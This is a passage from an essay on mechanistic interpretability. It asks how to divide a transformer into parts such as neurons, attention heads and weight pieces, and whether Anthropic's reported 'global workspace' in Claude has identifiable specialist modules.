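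The third criterion should prevent feature splitting. Suppose a link has a strength of 1 and the model uses it in ten contexts. We could split the link into ten copies of strength 1, one for each context, plus a leftover piece of strength −9, so that the total is still 1. In each context, the matching copy alone gives the right output. But if we also keep five of the unneeded copies, the link has a strength of 6 and the output is wrong. This division therefore fails the criterion, which allows us to keep or remove unneeded pieces in any combination.

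Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used 9,972, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. In a separate test, they varied the limit from half to four times that number. The number of pieces used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with the limit. This is good evidence that the limit doesn't set the number of pieces. But the main run used about 3,000 more pieces than the runs in this test, so something else about the procedure affects the total, perhaps the cut-off for counting a piece as used.

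The pieces often span several parts of the model's architecture. Each layer has six attention heads, which move information from one word to another in parallel. Most of the pieces Bushnaq and colleagues examined in the attention layers had weights in several heads. In the second layer, one head does the most to direct attention to the previous word, but others contribute. Removing a single piece that was spread over several heads greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other pieces of the same kind changed it very little.

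The method makes this result more likely. If two heads read the same direction, their weights can form one piece that spans both, and one piece meets the second criterion better than two. Someone who divided each head separately would never find such a piece. The experiment therefore shows that a compact description of the model can use pieces that span heads, but not that heads are the wrong parts for every purpose.

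The pieces also leave out some of what the model does. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method marked as having any importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The third criterion also holds only approximately. The researchers searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces and measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320.

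Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a division should have to withstand every possible removal, because an extreme search can exploit tiny effects that we would normally ignore. They suggest basing the standard on the removals researchers are likely to make. That is sensible, but it makes the acceptable divisions depend partly on what someone plans to do with them.

They describe their approach as "letting the network itself tell us what the form of its computation is", but they acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is. Sparse autoencoders are meant to give a short description of the activity, and their own method is meant to give a short description of the weights in use. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, which may differ from both. As with Dennett's bars, we have to say what we are describing, and in what language, before we can say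 which description is shortest.

### The case for single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too soon. Each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons that apply a nonlinear function to their inputs and send the results through another set of weights to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tested the output of those weights, where no nonlinearity singles out the axes. Arora and Wu's team instead tested the neurons themselves.

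The task was to choose the right form of a verb, such as "does" instead of "do" after "the athlete that the managers like". In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the block's outputs. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis explains why the neuron circuits were smaller than the output circuits. But the sentences followed four simple patterns, so the result may not extend to harder tasks.

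In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and their Goodfire colleagues, including Bushnaq, ran the same Llama model on ten million pieces of text without choosing tasks in advance. They noted which neurons mattered most for each prediction and linked neurons that often mattered together. They then grouped the neurons with the Constant Potts Model, a score that researchers also use to find communities in brain networks.

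One group has six neurons, in six different layers, that help the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. When the researchers removed all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are almost always active, the probability changed by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others could compensate.

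Such groups accounted for only part of the model's behaviour. For 10.3 per cent of new texts, a group of at most 128 neurons could stand in for all the neurons in at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The researchers used six settings for group size, and no single setting covered more than 5.7 per cent of the texts. They think different mechanisms need different settings, as we would expect on the plural-carvings view. They also say their method may have missed small groups that some behaviours depend on, so 10.3 per cent isn't an upper limit.

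Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the later layers of most of the models they studied, transcoder features that match single neurons make up about half of all feature activity or more. Researchers train a transcoder only on the inputs and outputs of the block of neurons, so its features could have matched other directions instead. The frequent match with neurons is therefore evidence that neurons are more than convenient labels. In the early layers, however, far fewer features match neurons.

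How easy a neuron is to interpret also depends on whether we count its weaker responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only the strongest responses were considered, but harder when weaker ones were included. Neurons also missed some specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron. The feature responded most strongly to the chosen phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the neuron almost never did.

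Shilov and colleagues mention Nick Cammarata's bolder proposal that many neurons that seem to have several meanings actually respond to one pattern across related cases. This is plausible for a neuron that responds to mathematics and computer code, but less so for one that responds to lipstick and wild boars.

### Architecture, training and the analyst

An architecture that applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately makes some axes matter, because a random rotation of the neurons would change what the model computes. Training determines what those axes represent, and it can give one neuron a clear function while spreading another function over many neurons or several attention heads. Which axes matter and how functions are distributed are facts about the model, so the view that its parts are the analyst's choice is wrong here too.

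The analyst still decides how many features an autoencoder can learn, how simple a piece of the weights must be, and which weak responses to ignore. Some of these choices affect only how finely we divide the model. For example, if a piece of the weights feeds just one neuron, we can describe it as part of that neuron's input. But other pieces span several attention heads, and each head contains parts of many pieces, so choosing between heads and pieces also changes where the boundaries fall.

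Knowing what we want to explain helps us choose the parts. If an engineer deletes one head to make the model faster, we need to know what that head does to predict the damage. If we want to know why the model attends to the previous word, we need the piece that spans several heads, since deleting any one head would remove only part of it.

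## Counting the specialists in a language model said to have a workspace

The choice between attention heads and pieces of weights matters to global workspace theory only if a language model has a workspace for its parts to share. Researchers at Anthropic think their model Claude has one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of representations that Claude can report and reason with, and compares them to the contents of the workspace in a human brain. It presents a lot of evidence about these representations, but much less about which specialists use them.

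### Representations that a model can put into words

People can usually describe what they are conscious of, so the researchers began by looking for activity that makes Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream alters the stream at the final layer, and averaged the result over positions in a thousand texts:

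J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer),

where h is the list of numbers in the stream. Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from whatever the same activity does in one particular sentence. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for all the activity that can be built by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without a limit, the directions could add up to almost anything, because there are more of them than numbers in the stream. They call the choice of limit "somewhat arbitrary", so the border of the workspace depends partly on a number the analyst picks. With this kind of limit, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

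This small share has a large effect on the model's answers. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

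The researchers also tested whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well. They used a different method to find the activity that represented the unspoken step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

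Other tasks bypass the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French" in its J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to, it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a wide enough band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on multi-step questions but hardly changed it on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements.

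Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a global workspace because Claude can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them in many other ways, while routine processing goes on without them. They also cite structural evidence, including that the J-space has meaningful contents only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Its capacity is also limited, since only about six words were present at any one time when Claude read a list of unrelated words. The blocks of neurons in the middle layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

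### Who receives the broadcast?

A broadcast needs receivers, and the most direct evidence for them comes from questions about France. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in exactly the same way whether the question was about the capital, the language, the continent or the currency, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

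Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that four different computations read the same representation. But it counts one computation for each question asked about a country, and a single computation that took the country and the question as inputs could give all four answers. To show that there are four, researchers would have to find a part of the model whose removal spoils answers about capitals but not currencies, and similar parts for the other questions.

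Anthropic also reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. The number of receivers is much larger if we count individual neurons than if we count blocks of neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the specialists. They write that a transformer has "no obviously separable input processors" and report no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". They usually call the receivers "circuits", without saying how many there are or where one ends.

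Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Their reply grew out of several exchanges with one of the Anthropic paper's authors, and the Anthropic team added experiments in response to their suggestions. They name vision, language and motor control as examples of specialists in the brain, but for Claude they mention only a "broad diversity of circuits". They say Claude's architecture doesn't separate modules from a workspace, but that such a separation develops with training.

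The experiments separate what is in the J-space from what isn't, but they don't show that the rest of the model is divided into modules. Dehaene and Naccache list several differences between Claude and a brain, including Claude's lack of recurrent activity and dedicated workspace neurons. They don't list a lack of modules, although their theory says that the workspace evolved to connect modules.

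Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long address this gap in a second invited reply, published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which connects specialized modules and sends the same information to all of them.

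Butlin and colleagues find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but they think Claude may consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication, rather than modules. If so, it is unclear what "global" means, because many circuits would neither receive the workspace's contents nor belong to a module that does. They also warn that the lens selects directions for their influence on later words, which may partly explain why those directions are so influential.

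### Three ways to divide one transformer

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with four layers of six attention heads each. This model shows how much the count of specialists can vary. It is far smaller than Claude, but both are transformers, so we can ask what its specialists would be if it had a workspace.

| Proposed specialists | Number | Do they work in parallel? | Main difficulty |
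|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | No | The first layers can't receive the broadcast |
| Attention heads | 24 | Six at a time | Some jobs are spread over several heads |
| Pieces of the weights | 9,972 | Yes, within a layer | Each piece does very little |

Layers are the worst candidates for specialists. In global workspace theory, specialists run in parallel, but each layer runs only after the one before it. Information also moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so what enters the J-space in the middle layers can't reach the first layers until the model has produced a word and read it back in. The first layers could therefore send information to the workspace but not receive its broadcasts.

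Attention heads fit the role of specialist better, since those in the same layer work in parallel and read the same stream. But some heads seem to belong to the workspace itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of the heads in Claude's middle layers are especially good at copying J-space contents from one position in the text to later ones. When they planted a concept in the J-space, Claude reported it 54 per cent of the time. Silencing these heads cut that to 9 per cent, while silencing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not lower it. In ordinary text, silencing the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions.

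The other heads could be specialists, but a head mostly moves information from one position to another. Butlin and colleagues' version of the theory requires a module to be capable of sophisticated work of its own. The pieces of the weights, each of which reads one direction and writes another, are even further from meeting that requirement. We could combine many pieces into a part that, say, parses sentences, but we would have to decide which ones to combine.

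Each of these divisions yields more than one part, but none yields many sophisticated specialists that work in parallel and all receive the broadcast. A much coarser division treats everything outside the J-space as one large automatic process. The experiment with the Spanish passage requires no finer division, because it shows only that some tasks use the J-space and others don't.

Models that take both pictures and text have a clearer boundary, because their designers build a vision encoder and a language decoder separately. Huang and Wang extended the Jacobian lens to both. However, the encoder too can send information but not receive it, since the decoder passes nothing back. Huang and Wang also found that models from different families share workspace-like functions although their internal organization differs, which suggests that we can learn little about a model's parts by finding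 these functions.

### Four modules by design

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built the boundaries between modules into their language model. The model is small, with 6.9 million parameters, and its four modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. Before producing each word, the model goes through four rounds. In each round, every module writes a message, the messages compete, and all four modules receive a weighted mixture of them.

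To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine both kinds of record. The first module might send the name of the person holding the football, and the second module then looks up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination. Or the first module might send the location itself, and the second module only passes it on. They call this relay. In both cases the model answers correctly, and fails if someone cuts the connection, so neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish them.

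In their test, the researchers run the model on one input but replace the first module's message with the one it produced for another input, the donor. In one example, the original input has Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital, while the donor has Bill in the kitchen with the football.

| What the second module does with the message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
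| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

If Bill were in the same place in both inputs, relay and recombination would predict the same answer, so He and Wu used only cases where all three answers differ. Across four trained models, the transplant produced the third answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, or 97.2 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent without it. They also left the transplanted message in place but restored the original request that the second module makes to its records. The model then gave the same answer as before the transplant in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases, so the message works by changing whose record the module looks up.

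This result depends on training as well as on the boundaries. Two other models have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. In both, the module that sends the message can read both sets of records and could work out the location alone. For one model, He and Wu scrambled the second module's records during training, so only the sender could find the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 new questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. But after the transplant, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the recombined answer in all 512. Although the boundaries were the same, the second module only relayed the sender's answer in the model trained on scrambled records, while it did part of the reasoning in the other.

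A built-in workspace can even go almost unused. He and Wu trained two more models with four modules and a competitive broadcast, but let one module read all the records and gave the output direct access to the workspace. When they stopped the modules from receiving the broadcast, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none. An analyst would count four modules from the design, but only one when counting those that did the reasoning.

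In another version of their model, He and Wu provide good evidence of three receivers, of a kind that the France experiment lacks. One module sends the same message to all three receivers, which separately hold records of people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent without it. Interfering with how one receiver used the message left the other two unchanged.

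The swaps in Claude are some evidence against relay. Changing "spider" to "ant" isn't enough on its own, because a direction that also carried the answer 6 would have the same effect. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, and in the France experiment, the direction for "China" would have had to carry four answers at once. Later layers therefore probably do their own computation on what they read from the J-space, though the swaps don't show how many parts share that computation.

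### What a workspace theorist could say

A theorist who wants to count Claude's specialists could accept only a division on which several independent methods agree, as in Wimsatt's test of robustness. The start of Claude's workspace comes fairly close to passing this test. Four statistics based on the lens place it about 38 per cent of the way through the layers. These statistics aren't independent of one another, but the researchers also tested Claude without the lens by giving it blends of two country names. In early layers the activity changed gradually with the blend, but from about the same depth onwards it switched sharply from one country to the other. The methods agree less about the specialists, since dividing the model into heads and dividing it into pieces of weights give conflicting boundaries. By this standard, nobody has yet shown that Claude has specialists, although future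 work might.

The number of specialists could also be a matter of degree. In the four-unit example, temperatures even out within a pair at rate 2 + 2w and between pairs at rate 4w. We could define the number of modules as 2 minus the ratio of the slower rate to the faster one, or

2 − 2w/(1 + w).

This gives 1.98 modules in the tight setting and 1.33 in the loose one, and the count can change smoothly. But if a theory makes specialists necessary for consciousness, its proponents have to explain what follows from having 1.33 of them. Dehaene and Naccache might accept that consciousness also comes in degrees, since they say that Claude has many of the features that point to "some degree of consciousness" on a functionalist view. Degrees don't help when two divisions draw their boundaries in different places, though, because even a fractional count depends on which units are counted.

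We could also define specialists as whatever writes to the workspace or reads from it. The theory in turn defines the workspace as what broadcasts to the specialists, so a critic will call this circular, but mutual definitions can be harmless. We define buyers and sellers in terms of each other, and a market can still have exactly five buyers. Besides, Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space by looking for words that Claude was ready to say, without mentioning specialists.

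The more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one reader. We can count buyers because we already know where one person ends and the next begins. But if we know only that something in Claude reads the J-space, we could treat all the readers as one. The theorist needs a rule for separating them, such as counting two readers as distinct if we can block one without affecting the other. The three receivers in He and Wu's paper pass that test, and researchers could try it on Claude.

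The definition also leaves out some processes that look like specialists. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. When the researchers changed J-space numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties, Claude's answer to a question about the length of a line changed from 46 to 65, but it still broke its lines in the same place. The process that decides where to break lines seems not to use the workspace, even though it is the sort of automatic, specialized process that the theory was meant to describe.

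Finally, the theorist could deny that the exact number of modules matters. That is reasonable for a brain, but one module may be a reasonable count for Claude. The theorist could reply by counting uses instead of parts. Dehaene and Naccache describe global availability as the capacity to select information for "deeper, flexible information processing", which doesn't mention modules. The number of uses also depends on how we divide them up, but a representation of France that helps answer questions about capitals, currencies and languages has several uses however we sensibly divide them.

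This is probably the best reply for someone who wants to say that Claude has a workspace now, because existing experiments support it. But it changes the theory, which originally required many specialists. Under the new requirement, a single general-purpose processor would be enough if it could put the same information to many uses.
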